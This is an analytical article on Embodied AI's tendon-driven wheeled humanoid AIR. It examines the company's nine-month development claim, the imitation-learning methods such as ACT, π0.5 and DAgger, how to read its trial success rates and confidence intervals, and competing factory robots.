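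Switzerland had a tendon-driven humanoid long before AIR. Roboy was a project of the University of Zurich's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with partners from industry, and a later version makes its arms compliant in a different way. Devanthro's *Roboy 3.0* describes "muscle units" that each combine a motor, a spring, a force sensor and a tendon made of the strong fibre Dyneema. The spring gives way even if the controller does nothing, and the sensor measures the tension directly, so the controller doesn't have to infer it from the motor. But the spring also lets the hand sag and wobble. The larger units pull with up to 300 N, so holding the 5 kg load in the example above would take four of them.

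AIR's arms could get their compliance from springs, from easily pushed motors, from software or from some mixture of these. ICTjournal doesn't specify which.

### The nine-month claim

Embodied AI says it built AIR in nine months, which would mean it started in early February 2026 if the period ended at the launch. The summary at the top of its press release gives no starting date and doesn't explain what counts as building. ICTjournal's article doesn't include the nine-month claim.

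The advertisement for thesis projects had been online since 14 January. It describes a lightweight, compliant, tendon-driven humanoid with a torso, two arms and a head on a wheeled base. This robot is clearly similar to AIR, though the advertisement doesn't name it. The company had therefore settled on the basic design before February, and had probably been thinking about it in 2025.

Some of the hardware existed too. The simulation project included matching the model to "existing hardware", which probably means at least a prototype arm, since the student was to begin with the arms. It could also mean something more complete, or parts of an earlier robot.

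Other parts of the advertisement suggest that much of the work was still to come. It describes the humanoid as "in development", and the student working on the head was to choose its cameras and motors, build prototypes and find ways for its movements to signal the robot's intentions to people nearby. A second student was to develop the teleoperation, starting from a leader arm, and a third was to work on switching between teleoperation and autonomous movement. The projects were for the coming semester, which would have fallen mostly within the nine months.

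The claim is therefore quite believable if it means that Embodied AI took nine months to turn a chosen design and some early hardware into a complete machine, but false if it means that the company started from nothing in February and finished the robot in November. The nine months may also have ended before the launch. If the team finished the robot in September, they began in December 2025, and the prototype in the advertisement could have been part of the same effort.

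Under any of these interpretations, the nine months leave out a lot of earlier work. The founders had been building cable-driven arms since at least 2023, and AIR runs the same AI software as the company's two-arm cell.

Nine months is not unusually fast for a first humanoid. The company Humanoid reports seven months for its own prototype. According to Eurotec's *Switzerland’s first tendon-controlled humanoid robot* (2012), the team behind the original Roboy started in June 2012 and planned to present it on 9 March 2013, about nine months later. However, Roboy was a research robot for a public event and was not expected to work shifts.

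AIR's short development time gives little evidence of how long its cables will last. A joint that moved once every 10 seconds for 16 hours a day would complete only about 1.6 million cycles in nine months, and AIR was under construction for most of that time. Embodied AI may have tested individual joints faster on a bench, as 1X did with its wrists. If so, the number of cycles before a cable needs replacing would be more useful to a factory than the development time.

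## How the robots learn a task on the production line

AIR can't do a customer's task when it arrives at the factory. Embodied AI first has to collect demonstrations by teleoperation and train a policy on them.

### From remote control to autonomy

The operator controls the robot's arms through teleoperation, which directly records the movements that the robot's joints have to make. A film of human hands would not contain those movements. Teleoperation is also a quick test of the robot's hardware. If a skilled operator can't get a plug into its socket with AIR's grippers, a policy that copies the operator probably won't manage it either.

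Embodied AI was still working out the controls in January 2026. In its advertisement for thesis projects, it proposed extending the leader-arm control to the head, torso and wheels, with motion capture and joysticks as alternatives. It also wanted experiments with vibration and other feedback that would let the operator feel contact. Without such feedback, the operator has to judge from a picture whether the plug is touching the rim, and may push too hard or move very slowly, habits that the policy then copies.

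The recordings presumably include camera images, although ICTjournal mentions only the operator's actions.

A person can still step in once the trained robot works by itself. Netzwoche doesn't specify whether the robot calls for help or somebody has to watch it, which greatly affects how much labour the robot saves. A policy computes a movement for any image, even one unlike its training data, so the robot doesn't automatically stop in an unfamiliar situation. Engineers have to add a separate check, such as a limit on the contact force or on the time for each step.

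ICTjournal describes the AI software as developed in-house. But Embodied AI's job advert *Software Engineer, Robot Learning & Interfaces* asks for people who integrate existing libraries rather than build from scratch. One of these libraries is LeRobot, an open-source collection of robot learning tools. The company may well have written the system that connects the libraries, while the learning algorithms come largely from published research. That research is therefore a fairly good guide to what AIR's software can do.

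### What a month could yield

ICTjournal reports that the robot can become autonomous in less than a month, while Netzwoche reports that this usually happens within a month. Neither article explains when the month begins or how often the robot has to succeed to count as autonomous.

Suppose the task takes 30 seconds and an operator demonstrates it four hours a day for 20 working days. That gives 480 recordings a day and 9,600 in total, or 80 hours of material. But somebody has to put the parts back after each attempt. If this takes another 30 seconds, the total falls to 4,800 recordings.

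Even that is far more than one task usually needs. At Analog Devices, He and colleagues collected only about 100 demonstrations of each phase of their cable task. A thousand recordings would take about four days, including the time to put the parts back.

The rest of the month would go to installing the robot, adapting its grippers, training, testing and correcting. Testing alone takes a while if the customer wants high reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, engineers need about 300 attempts without a failure, or about 470 with one failure. Strictly speaking, they should repeat the test whenever they retrain the policy.

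A month therefore seems realistic for a short task at one workstation. But all the recordings then come from the same few weeks, so they may not include low winter sun through a window or a stiffer cable from a new supplier.

### ACT

Another Embodied AI job advert, *Junior-mid lvl robotics and AI engineer*, gives "ACT, Pi0.5, etc" as examples of policies the new employee might try out and improve. This doesn't show whether AIR runs either of them. ACT is a small policy that learns one task from scratch, while π0.5 is a large one that has already learned from many robots.

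Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) in the 2023 paper *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models. "Chunking" means the policy predicts a block of future actions at once. A typical block covered two seconds and held 100 actions, each a set of target joint positions for both arms.

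Predicting actions in blocks helps the robot handle pauses, among other things. Suppose the operator holds the plug still in front of the socket for half a second before pushing. The images during the pause all look the same, so a policy that predicts only the next action learns mostly to keep still, and the robot may wait there forever. If the policy predicts the next two seconds of actions, the block includes the push.

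The simplest way to train such a policy would be to minimise the difference between its predictions and the recorded actions. But operators don't always do a task the same way. If they pass an obstacle on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half, a prediction in the middle leads straight into it. During training, ACT therefore uses a second network that condenses each recorded block into a short list of numbers, *z*, which can encode the operator's manner, such as left or right, or fast or slow. The policy receives *z* along with the images and joint positions. Training then reduces this quantity, called the loss:

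loss = average of |predicted action − recorded action| + *β* × *KL*

*KL* measures how far the distribution of *z* is from a standard bell curve, and *β* sets the weight given to this distance. Without the second term, *z* could contain the answer the policy is supposed to predict, and the policy would be useless on the production line, where there is no recorded block to condense into *z*. On the line, *z* is always zero, so the robot always does the task in the same manner.

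The policy computes a new block at every step, which means that several blocks contain a prediction for the same moment. ACT takes a weighted average of them:

weight = *e*^(−*mi*)

Here *i* is 0 for the oldest prediction, 1 for the next oldest and so on, and *m* is a small positive number. Suppose three successive blocks put a joint at 30.0, 30.6 and 31.5 degrees for the same moment. With *m* = 0.1, the weights are 1, 0.90 and 0.82, and the joint goes to about 30.7 degrees. The averaging smooths the movement, but because the oldest prediction counts most, the robot responds more slowly to new images, which is a problem if a plug has just slipped.

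Zhao and colleagues reported success rates of 80 to 90% on tasks such as slotting a battery into a device, after about ten minutes of demonstrations per task. This was remarkable in 2023, especially on cheap hardware. The result now mainly shows how little data a single task may need when the setting hardly changes.

### π0.5

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) presented a much larger policy from the American company Physical Intelligence. The policy was meant to let a robot work in homes it had never been in. It starts from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text to answer questions about pictures, and adds a part that outputs movements.

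The training data include recordings of several types of robot in homes and laboratories, images from the web with captions or questions, and examples in which the model must name the next step of a longer job. The web images contain no robot movements, but they help the model recognise a mitten or a microwave that no robot in the data has touched. When the robot works, the model can first write a short instruction for itself, such as "pick up the mitten", and then compute the movements for it.

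To compute the movements, π0.5 uses a method called flow matching. The training software takes a recorded block of actions *a* and a block of random numbers *n*, and mixes them:

mixture = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*n*

where *τ* is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, *τ*, the images and the instruction, and has to output the direction from the random block to the recorded one, *a* − *n*. The loss is the squared difference between its output and that direction.

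When the robot works, there is no recorded block. The software starts with random numbers, uses the network to calculate the direction, moves the numbers a small part of the way and repeats the process. After about ten steps, the numbers form a usable movement. This handles the obstacle well because some random starting points lead to a path on the left, others lead to a path on the right, and few end up in between.

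A company would normally fine-tune π0.5, which means continuing the model's training on the company's own recordings. Embodied AI would have to do this for AIR, because the robot's tendon-driven arms are too new to have been in the original training data.

The size of π0.5 also makes it harder to run on a robot's onboard computer. The job advert that names the model asks for experience with edge computing, which means running software on or near the robot instead of in a data centre. According to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026), Multiverse Computing found that the original model ran out of memory on a small onboard computer, while its own versions, about 60% smaller, fit. AIR's torso and wheeled base have room for a bigger computer, so the model's size probably matters more for cost and battery life than for whether it can run on the robot.

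### Why small errors grow

Things rarely go wrong for a skilled operator, so the recordings used for imitation learning contain few examples of how to recover. Better networks reduce this weakness but don't remove it.

If the policy moves the gripper 2 mm too far to the left, the next image differs slightly from anything in the recordings. The next prediction is therefore a little worse, and the gripper drifts further. After a few seconds, the plug may be beside the socket, in a position that the operators never let it reach while recording.

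Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula for how bad this can get, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the policy chooses a wrong action with probability *ε* in the situations that the expert encounters. The expected number of mistakes over the whole task can then exceed the expert's by as much as:

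*T*²*ε*

The policy can make its first mistake at any of the *T* steps, with a probability of about *ε* at each step. In the worst case it never recovers, so all the remaining steps, up to *T* of them, are wrong too.

At 15 actions a second, a 30-second task has 450 steps. A policy that made one mistake in 10,000 steps and always recovered at once would make 450 × 0.0001 = 0.045 mistakes per attempt, or about one in every 22 attempts. The worst case is 450² × 0.0001, or about 20 mistakes per attempt. Doubling the length of the task doubles the number of mistakes with immediate recovery but quadruples the worst case.

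This is an upper limit, and mistakes do much less harm in many real tasks. For instance, a funnel-shaped socket guides a slightly misplaced plug back into line, and a compliant arm may do the same. But Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do reach quadratic growth, so no general proof can give a better guarantee for plain imitation. The theorem also treats each action as right or wrong, which suits button presses in a video game better than joint angles.

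ACT predicts actions in blocks, which reduces the number of separate decisions. With 15 actions per block and no new prediction until the block ends, the 450 steps require 30 decisions. This helps only if the actions in a block tend to be right or wrong together. If a block is 15 times as likely to contain a mistake as a single action, that cancels out the benefit of making fewer decisions. The robot also can't respond to new images during a block, which is presumably why the policy at Analog Devices carried out only the first fifth of each one.

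### Corrections by a person

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is to collect data in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works like this:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the software trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy carries out the task, mistakes included.
3. For each situation that came up, the expert supplies the action they would have chosen.
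4. The software adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the policy that performs best in a final check goes into use.

Under certain assumptions, the extra mistakes then grow only linearly, as *uTε* plus a constant. Here *ε* is the error rate of the best single policy in hindsight, measured in the situations that the policies themselves run into. *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

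The benefit depends on *u*. An operator can straighten a crooked plug in a second or two, so *u* is small. But if the robot has bent a contact pin or dropped a screw into the housing, even the expert can't rescue the attempt, and *u* can be as large as *T*, in which case the formula gives *T*²*ε* again. Corrections are therefore most useful when mistakes can be reversed, and a customer can make a task easier to learn by reducing the risk of damage.

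The theoretical guarantee also requires many rounds. The number grows roughly in proportion to *uT*, and faster when each round yields only a few attempts. Nobody would retrain a factory robot hundreds of times for one task. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no physical damage, and it did better than earlier methods.

Step 3 is also awkward on a real robot, because a person can't easily steer an arm that keeps following its policy regardless of their input. Usually, the person instead takes full control when something goes wrong, brings the robot back on course and returns control to the policy, while the system records the correction. Embodied AI seems to plan this, since people can step in while AIR is working and the company's software advert lists DAgger among the tools to integrate. The guarantee no longer applies exactly, because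 the person corrects only the situations they notice, but the recordings still gain examples of recovery, which they lacked most.

### One person, several segments

The thesis advertisement of January 2026 lists long tasks, recovery and large changes of task among the things that robots trained by imitation learning still struggle with. As an intermediate step towards deployment, it proposes "human-supervised semi-autonomy", in which the robot carries out short segments by itself and a person coordinates them.

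According to the formula, splitting a task into *k* equal segments cuts the worst case to 1/*k* of its value, provided a person checks the robot after each segment and corrects whatever has gone wrong. With three segments, each has 150 steps and a worst case of 150² × 0.0001 = 2.25 mistakes. The worst-case total is therefore less than 7, compared with 20 for the uninterrupted task.

The more often a robot gets stuck, the more of a person's time it takes up. Suppose it repeats a 30-second task 120 times an hour and needs two minutes of help each time it gets stuck. If it gets stuck in 10% of attempts, it needs 24 minutes of help an hour, so one person can look after two robots at most. At 1%, it needs less than three minutes, and one person could in principle look after twenty. These figures don't account for the stoppages slowing the robot down. The robot must also be able to call for help,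 because the factory saves very little labour if somebody has to watch for mistakes.

The advertisement doesn't specify whether AIR would later work this way, and the company now describes robots that carry out tasks autonomously. Each deployment may begin with semi-autonomous operation.

### Does each deployment speed up the next?

According to ICTjournal, Embodied AI expects the data from each deployment to make learning easier and faster for later robots. Other companies make similar promises. A caption in The Star's *In the AI 'Robogym', machines train to be more like humans* (2026), an article about the German company Neura Robotics, describes a "shared brain" that lets every robot benefit when one learns a skill.

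The claim is easy to believe when the second robot is a copy of the first and does the same job at the same kind of workstation. The factory can load the same policy and may need only a few new demonstrations. Even then, the robots could differ because the cables that serve as AIR's tendons stretch and wear by different amounts.

Transferring a skill is harder when the robots differ. A policy that outputs joint angles for one arm won't work on an arm with different proportions. Engineers can have the policy output the gripper's position instead and let each robot compute its own joint angles, but one arm may not reach everywhere that another can. ICTjournal compares the company's idea with EPFL research it covered in April 2026 on transferring skills between robots of different designs. Embodied AI itself needs some form of this transfer for recordings from its two-arm cell to help AIR.

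Cameras are another difficulty. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) found that π0.5's success rate in picking up objects fell to 2% with the wrist camera covered and to 20% with the scene-facing camera covered. The success rate also fell when the arm started from an unusual pose, but changes in brightness had little effect. If AIR's cameras are positioned differently from those on the two-arm cell, a policy from the cell will probably need a lot of retraining.

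Software that plans a robot's movements is easier to transfer to a different body. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that locates objects with ready-made vision models and then calculates a path, without any demonstrations. The team moved it to different hardware within a few hours and added a new skill, wiping a whiteboard, in less than a day. Both took far less than a month. But the system looks at the scene only once and then carries out the whole plan without checking, and failed grasps caused over half of its failures. It would be a poor choice for a hanging cable, and the team suggests learned policies for cables.

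Transfer between different tasks is the most valuable kind for Embodied AI, because two factories will rarely need the same task done. It is also the least certain, because 80 hours of plugging one cable into one socket contain far less variety than 80 hours of many tasks. The American research institute Ai2 (2026) released more than 700 hours of demonstrations by two-armed robots, which it called the largest open dataset of its kind. Nine month-long deployments at 80 hours each would produce more data than that, but would cover at most nine tasks. Customers may also object to sharing recordings of their production lines, which could show unreleased products.

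Embodied AI could test its claim by publishing how many demonstrations the robot needed to reach a given success rate in each successive deployment. The launch coverage doesn't include these figures.

### General policies in unfamiliar places

The results of 2026 show rapid progress, but they do not yet show a general policy that can do new tasks in new places. With such a policy, Embodied AI would hardly need demonstrations.

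MolmoSpaces is a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes with eight basic tasks, such as picking things up and opening drawers. Kim and colleagues used it to test policies without any extra training on the tasks, which is a harder test than many older ones. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports that two popular benchmarks mostly measure whether a policy is familiar with particular objects and scenes. For picking up objects, MolmoSpaces scores had a correlation of 0.96 with success rates on real robots.

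π0.5 did well at closing things and badly at putting things in the right place. The first two rows of the table come from Wizwand's *Close on MolmoSpace* and Wizwand's *Pick & Place on MolmoSpace*, pages that collect benchmark scores, and the third from *Atomic Policy* (2026).

| Task in an unfamiliar simulated scene | π0.5 | Newer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer, cupboard or appliance | 65.1% | 70.8% (MolmoAct 2) |
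| Put an object into or onto another | 13.6% | 26.7% (MolmoAct 2) |
| Put an object next to another | 3.0% | 48.5% (Atomic Policy) |

The comparison in the last row isn't quite fair, because Atomic Policy had extra training on simulated examples of the task. But even after fine-tuning for the task, π0.5 reached only 7.5%. Shen and colleagues compared π0.5 with their planner in simulation and on real robots. They found that π0.5 struggled with multi-step jobs, tight spaces and scenes full of irrelevant objects. Its strength was continuing to react to new images while it moved.

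These scores don't predict how well AIR will perform, because the benchmark changes the room in every attempt, while a factory robot may spend months at one bench with the same lighting, trays and parts. A policy that fails in most unfamiliar kitchens can still become very reliable at a single workstation. But the low scores do suggest that with a model like π0.5, the company would have to collect new demonstrations for nearly every new task.

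Newer models may reduce the number of examples AIR needs to learn a task. Ai2 reports that an outside company, Cortex AI, tested Ai2's MolmoAct 2 against π0.5 and three other models on eight two-armed tasks, and that MolmoAct 2 came first in seven. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of household tasks from start to finish in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. Figure's model, Helix 2.5 (unrelated to the Helix arm), managed only 9% without a dataset of human behaviour. The difference is good evidence that broad data from elsewhere can help in a new place, which is the principle behind Embodied AI's claim. It is weaker evidence for the claim itself, because recordings from a handful of factories are much narrower than that data.

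General language models could also change how the robots learn. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, with very good results after five rounds. Painting tolerates small errors better than plugging in a cable does, and the model could look at each picture before starting the next. But if such models can work out the steps of a new job from a description, demonstrations may be necessary only for the delicate moments, such as the final push into the socket.

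### Training between shifts

AIR collects recordings while it works, and the software trains a new policy on them afterwards. The headline of Embodied AI's press release describes AIR as a robot that "learns on the job", but nothing in the company's procedure suggests that it improves while working, as a person learning on the job does.

If the training happens between shifts, the policy does not change during a shift. A robot that jams a certain plug at nine in the morning will probably jam the same kind of plug at three in the afternoon, however often somebody corrects it in between. The robot still learns on the production line in a looser sense, since the demonstrations come from the real workstation and the corrections from real production.

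For a factory, this is arguably better than constant learning, because engineers can test a fixed policy before a shift and go back to the previous version if the new one is worse. Retraining on new corrections sometimes spoils movements that worked before. A robot that changed its behaviour during the shift would be much harder to check, particularly when working next to people.

The software advert also lists reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries out variations by itself and keeps what works. This would be closer to what people usually mean by learning on the job, and it could find faster movements than the operator's. But the robot has to fail fairly often to learn this way, and on a production line every failure can ruin a part or hold up the next station. Embodied AI would more likely use a spare robot away from the line or a simulation, although the robot's tendon-driven arms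 are hard to simulate.

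## Paid trials in customers' plants, 2026

Embodied AI has run paid trials of its robots in customers' factories. According to ICTjournal, the customers were large manufacturers, including a consumer electronics company and a global supplier to the automotive and other industries. Embodied AI reports an average success rate of 95% for its earlier robots, which share AIR's software but not its body.

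The best known of these is the two-arm cell, a fixed workstation that one customer already uses on its production line. In a test at an unnamed consumer electronics maker, the cell handled cables with 98% reliability, according to company figures in Netzwoche. The customer had set a target of 90%. The electronics maker is probably the one ICTjournal mentions, but it may not be the customer with the cell on its line.

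"Handling cables" could mean moving a loose cable from a box to a tray or pushing its plug into a tight socket, which is much harder. ChinaTechNews' *China Claims Initial Scale Deployment Achievement of Embodied AI* (2026) describes a partnership to bring robots into the plants of THB Group, a large Chinese maker of car wiring, for the difficult job of assembling cable bundles. 98% is a strong result if Embodied AI's cell did comparable work, but much less impressive if it only picked cables up and put them down.

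Even less is public about the trial at the automotive and industrial supplier. ICTjournal gives neither the task nor a separate success rate.

The 95% average could include a poor result. If there were only two trials, counted equally, and the cable test was one of them, the other robot succeeded 92% of the time. If the company pooled all the attempts, a long trial could outweigh the others. For example, 980 successes in 1,000 attempts at one plant and 160 in 200 at another average 95%, although the second robot failed one time in five.

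### From the cell to AIR

It is hard to guess how much of this performance AIR will match. Its wheeled base adds a source of error that a fixed cell doesn't have. If AIR parks one degree off its intended angle, a hand 0.6 m from the centre of rotation is about 1 cm out of place. The cameras can help correct this if the recordings include enough examples of slightly crooked parking. The policy also has to handle AIR's tendon-driven arms.

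Trials of AIR are already under way at several manufacturers' sites, according to ICTjournal, which gives no results and doesn't specify whether the manufacturers are paying. The summary of Embodied AI's press release is less specific. It describes the robot as "already being tested with global manufacturers", which could include tests of a customer's parts in Embodied AI's own laboratory.

### Trials, contracts and orders

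In a paid trial, a manufacturer pays to find out whether a robot can do a job, usually with no obligation to continue afterwards. The payment is a good sign because it means solving the problem is worth some money to the customer. But it may not cover the robot company's costs, and ICTjournal doesn't report how much the customers paid.

A paid trial normally involves a contract, so a start-up that announces contracts with major OEMs (original equipment manufacturers, which make finished products or major parts under their own names) may have sold them only trials. The consumer electronics company probably counts as an OEM. The automotive supplier does too under this definition, though people in the car industry often reserve the term for carmakers. ICTjournal's report on the launch mentions the paid trials and the cell, but no contract for a larger number of robots.

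An order commits the customer to buying machines on agreed terms. Large announcements in robotics often don't include that commitment. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports a signed agreement between a logistics company and a robot maker, but the rollout depends on successful trials, so the number could be far below 1,000 if those go badly.

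Pre-orders are also hard to interpret. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*, the company Humanoid claims 34,000 of them. Their value depends on whether customers have paid deposits and how easily they can cancel.

Embodied AI had not opened orders for AIR when it launched the robot. The customer with the two-arm cell may have bought it, or may be renting or still testing it. The only sale to a named buyer listed on startup.ch was to MIT in 2024, when the company was making soft arms.

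### Failures in a shift

If a robot makes one attempt every 30 seconds, it makes 960 attempts in an eight-hour shift. At a 95% success rate, 48 of them fail, or one every ten minutes.

The loss is larger if the robot has to wait for help. If each failure stops it for two minutes, the average attempt at a 95% success rate takes 36 seconds (30 + 0.05 × 120). The robot then makes only 800 attempts in the shift, and 760 succeed.

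| Success rate | Failures in 960 attempts | Working time between failures | Successes per shift, with two-minute stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96 | 5 minutes | 617 |
| 95% | 48 | 10 minutes | 760 |
| 98% | 19 | 25 minutes | 871 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 100 minutes | 936 |

In this example, a robot at 98% produces 41% more than one at 90%. At 90%, the robot would stand still for more than two hours of the shift. The electronics maker therefore probably set its target as a threshold for taking the project further, not as the rate it would want in regular production.

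Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's humanoids succeeded 98% of the time at a station for self-tapping nuts in the company's car plant, compared with 99% for human workers. The robots therefore failed about twice as often. A worker who fumbles a nut also usually notices and picks up another one, while a robot may need someone to come over.

The problem gets worse when several robots work in sequence. If ten stations each succeed 98% of the time, only 82% of products get through all ten without a failure. Storage space between the stations would keep one stoppage from halting the whole line, but somebody would still have to deal with the failures.

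### What counts as a success

The same multiplication applies to the steps within a task. Suppose a robot has to find a cable, grasp it, turn the plug, insert it and let go. If each step works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole task works about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). At 95% per step, it works only 77% of the time. To reach 98% overall, each step has to work about 99.6% of the time.

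The launch coverage doesn't specify whether Embodied AI's average refers to whole tasks or, like the 76% at Analog Devices, to steps. The steps aren't quite independent, since a clean grasp makes the insertion easier, but the two methods can still give very different figures.

Second tries can also raise the success rate. A robot that misses a cable can often open its gripper and reach again. If each try has an 86% chance of success, even after a miss, the robot succeeds within two tries about 98% of the time. Counting this as a success is reasonable if the second try is quick and damages nothing, but the success rate doesn't show the extra time. Second tries also help less when the cause of the first failure, such as an unusually stiff cable, makes the second fail too.

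Human help can also raise a reported reliability figure. Suppose a robot finishes 93 of 100 attempts alone, and an operator steers it through another five by teleoperation. The customer gets 98 finished parts, and a company could call that 98% reliability, even though the robot was autonomous in only 93% of attempts and someone had to be available for the rest.

Somebody also has to check the result, because a plug can look fully inserted in a camera image and still have poor contact. An electrical test would find many of these faults, which might be recorded as successes after a quick visual check.

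### Why the number of attempts matters

A success rate from a short trial may be mostly luck. Embodied AI's 98% could mean 49 successes in 50 attempts or 9,800 in 10,000, and Netzwoche doesn't report the number of attempts.

A confidence interval is a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated trials. This 95% is unrelated to the company's average. The simplest formula works badly near 100%. For 98 successes in 100 attempts, it gives a range from 95.3% to 100.7%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%.

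The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* attempts, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The *z*² terms shift the centre of the range towards 50%, and this shift shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval | Excludes the 90% target? |
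|---|---|---|---|
| 49 of 50 | 98% | 89.5% to 99.6% | no |
| 98 of 100 | 98% | 93.0% to 99.4% | yes |
| 941 of 960 | 98% | 96.9% to 98.7% | yes |

After 50 attempts, the customer couldn't quite rule out a true success rate below the target. After 100 attempts it could, but the cell might still have been no better at cables than the 95% average across the company's trials. The last row represents one full shift at one attempt every 30 seconds, so even a one-day trial could have settled both questions.

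These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which isn't true in a factory. A new batch of cables may be stiffer than the last, and a bumped camera can cause dozens of failures in a row. The customer therefore learns less from a thousand attempts on one quiet afternoon than from a thousand spread over several weeks. The interval also doesn't correct for selection. If a company tunes its robot for a month and reports the best day, the reported rate will probably be too high, however many attempts that day included.

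### What a plant manager would still need to know

ICTjournal and Netzwoche don't report the robot's cycle time compared with a worker's, the number of human interventions per hour, the damage to parts or the hours of operation in Embodied AI's trials. These figures would also help a plant manager decide whether to use the robot.

If a worker handles a cable in 10 seconds and the robot takes 30, the factory needs three robots to match one person during a shift. A slow robot can still pay off if it also works at night. The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours* describes a test of two fixed Dyna Robotics arms that worked at 60% of human speed with a 99.4% success rate. At that speed, 24 hours of robot work equal a little over 14 hours of human work, or almost two shifts.

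The number of failures in a shift also depends on the cycle time. The Robot Report's *Sanctuary AI validates physical AI performance at Tier 1 automotive supplier* (2026) gives a success rate above 99.5% for plugging in wires, with a cycle time of 2.54 seconds. Sanctuary AI checked the result against the customer's live production benchmarks. At this pace, a robot would make about 11,300 attempts in eight hours, and at exactly 99.5% it would fail 57 times. That is three times as many failures as the robot in the earlier example has at 98%, but the faster robot would also complete about 12 times as many insertions.

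At 120 attempts an hour, a 98% success rate means 2.4 failures an hour. The number of human interventions could be lower if the robot recovers from some failures itself, or higher if people often step in before an attempt fails. It also matters who has to step in, because a worker at the next station may be able to straighten a cable, but an error in the robot's control policy may require an engineer.

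Embodied AI's own staff seem to be involved at the customers' plants, since its job advert for a junior or mid-level robotics engineer includes helping to deploy robots at customer sites. This is normal for a young company and a quick way to find faults. But if a robot's success rate depends on an engineer adjusting it every morning, that rate may not last after the engineer leaves.

If the gripper misses a cable, the robot loses time but the part is still good. If the robot pushes a crooked plug too hard, it may bend the contacts or crack a circuit board. Suppose one failure in ten ruins a €200 board. At a 98% success rate, the 19 failures in a shift would cost about €380 in boards, which could easily cancel out the savings in labour. The same failure rate might hardly matter with a cheap plastic part. Compliant arms should reduce the damage, but a trial would have to confirm this by counting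 scrapped parts.

A robot can work well for an hour and still be unsuitable for a factory, because dust, heat, wear and loose screws take time to cause trouble. Siemens reports that Humanoid's HMND 01 moved 60 plastic boxes an hour in a trial, with more than eight hours of uptime and a success rate above 90%. Eight hours is only one shift. Embodied AI could report a much longer period for the cell on its customer's line, since that cell is already used in production. AIR's hours would have to be counted separately, because running the cell doesn't wear AIR's tendons.

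## The launch in November 2026 and the robots AIR competes with

Embodied AI unveiled AIR at Humanoid Europe in Munich on 6 November 2026 and issued a press release the same day through Business Wire, a paid distribution service. ICTjournal published an article by Alexia Muanza on 10 November. Netzwoche ran a German version of her reporting the next day, so the two Swiss articles aren't independent of each other.

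Muanza attributes the performance figures to Embodied AI or its investor Look AI Ventures, and the company supplied the photograph. She quotes no customer, visitor or outside engineer, so her coverage would probably repeat any mistake the company or its investor made. She points out that the 95% average from the paid trials comes from earlier robots, which is easy to miss in an announcement about AIR.

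She announces in her article that orders will open but gives no date. In the month after the launch, no price, order or test result for AIR seems to have become public.

### What a demonstration could have shown

ICTjournal doesn't mention whether AIR did any work in Munich, such as handling cables, or was only on display.

Even a working robot can be hard to judge at a trade fair. It may be replaying stored movements, or a hidden operator may be steering it by teleoperation, which Embodied AI needs for training anyway. Visitors can test for stored movements by shifting the cable a few centimetres before the robot reaches for it, but this doesn't rule out an operator, who would adjust to the change.

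A film is even weaker evidence, because the company can choose which attempt to publish. A robot that succeeds only half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts (1 − 0.5⁵). Twenty autonomous successes in a row, with the number of attempts fixed beforehand, would support a success rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. At one attempt every 30 seconds, that test would take ten minutes, so the company could run it at a fair.

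Embodied AI seems to care about live demonstrations. In June 2026 it advertised for a software engineer to develop functions for customers and demonstrate them live. Applicants could describe an imperfect prototype they had built quickly and shown to a user. Showing users early versions is a sensible way for a small company to find out what customers want, but a robot that performs well in a demonstration may still need a lot of work before it can run for a whole shift.

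### Robots for the same factories

The closest European comparison is HMND 01, the wheeled two-armed robot that the London company Humanoid tried out at Siemens.

Siemens (2026) announced that trial together with Humanoid, so the customer has at least publicly backed the figures. But Siemens has its own interest in a good result, because the same announcement promotes its partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia on AI-driven factories. At 60 boxes an hour, a success rate just above 90% would mean nearly six failures an hour. The trial also used plastic boxes, which are much easier to handle than cables.

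Humanoid is further ahead in manufacturing. Bosch is to build Humanoid's wheeled robots under contract, according to Stanciuc. A start-up can assemble its first few robots by hand and adjust each one until it works, but to sell hundreds, it has to make them nearly identical. For AIR, that includes the tension and friction of every tendon.

Two Chinese robots also combine two arms with wheels. AGIBOT's G2 works at Longcheer, which makes phones and tablets for other brands, and Galbot's S1 works at the battery maker CATL. The G2 may be the more direct competitor, since Embodied AI ran its cable test at a consumer electronics company. Much of the lifting in a battery plant would be too heavy for AIR, because a battery module can weigh tens of kilograms and AIR's payload is 5 kg per arm.

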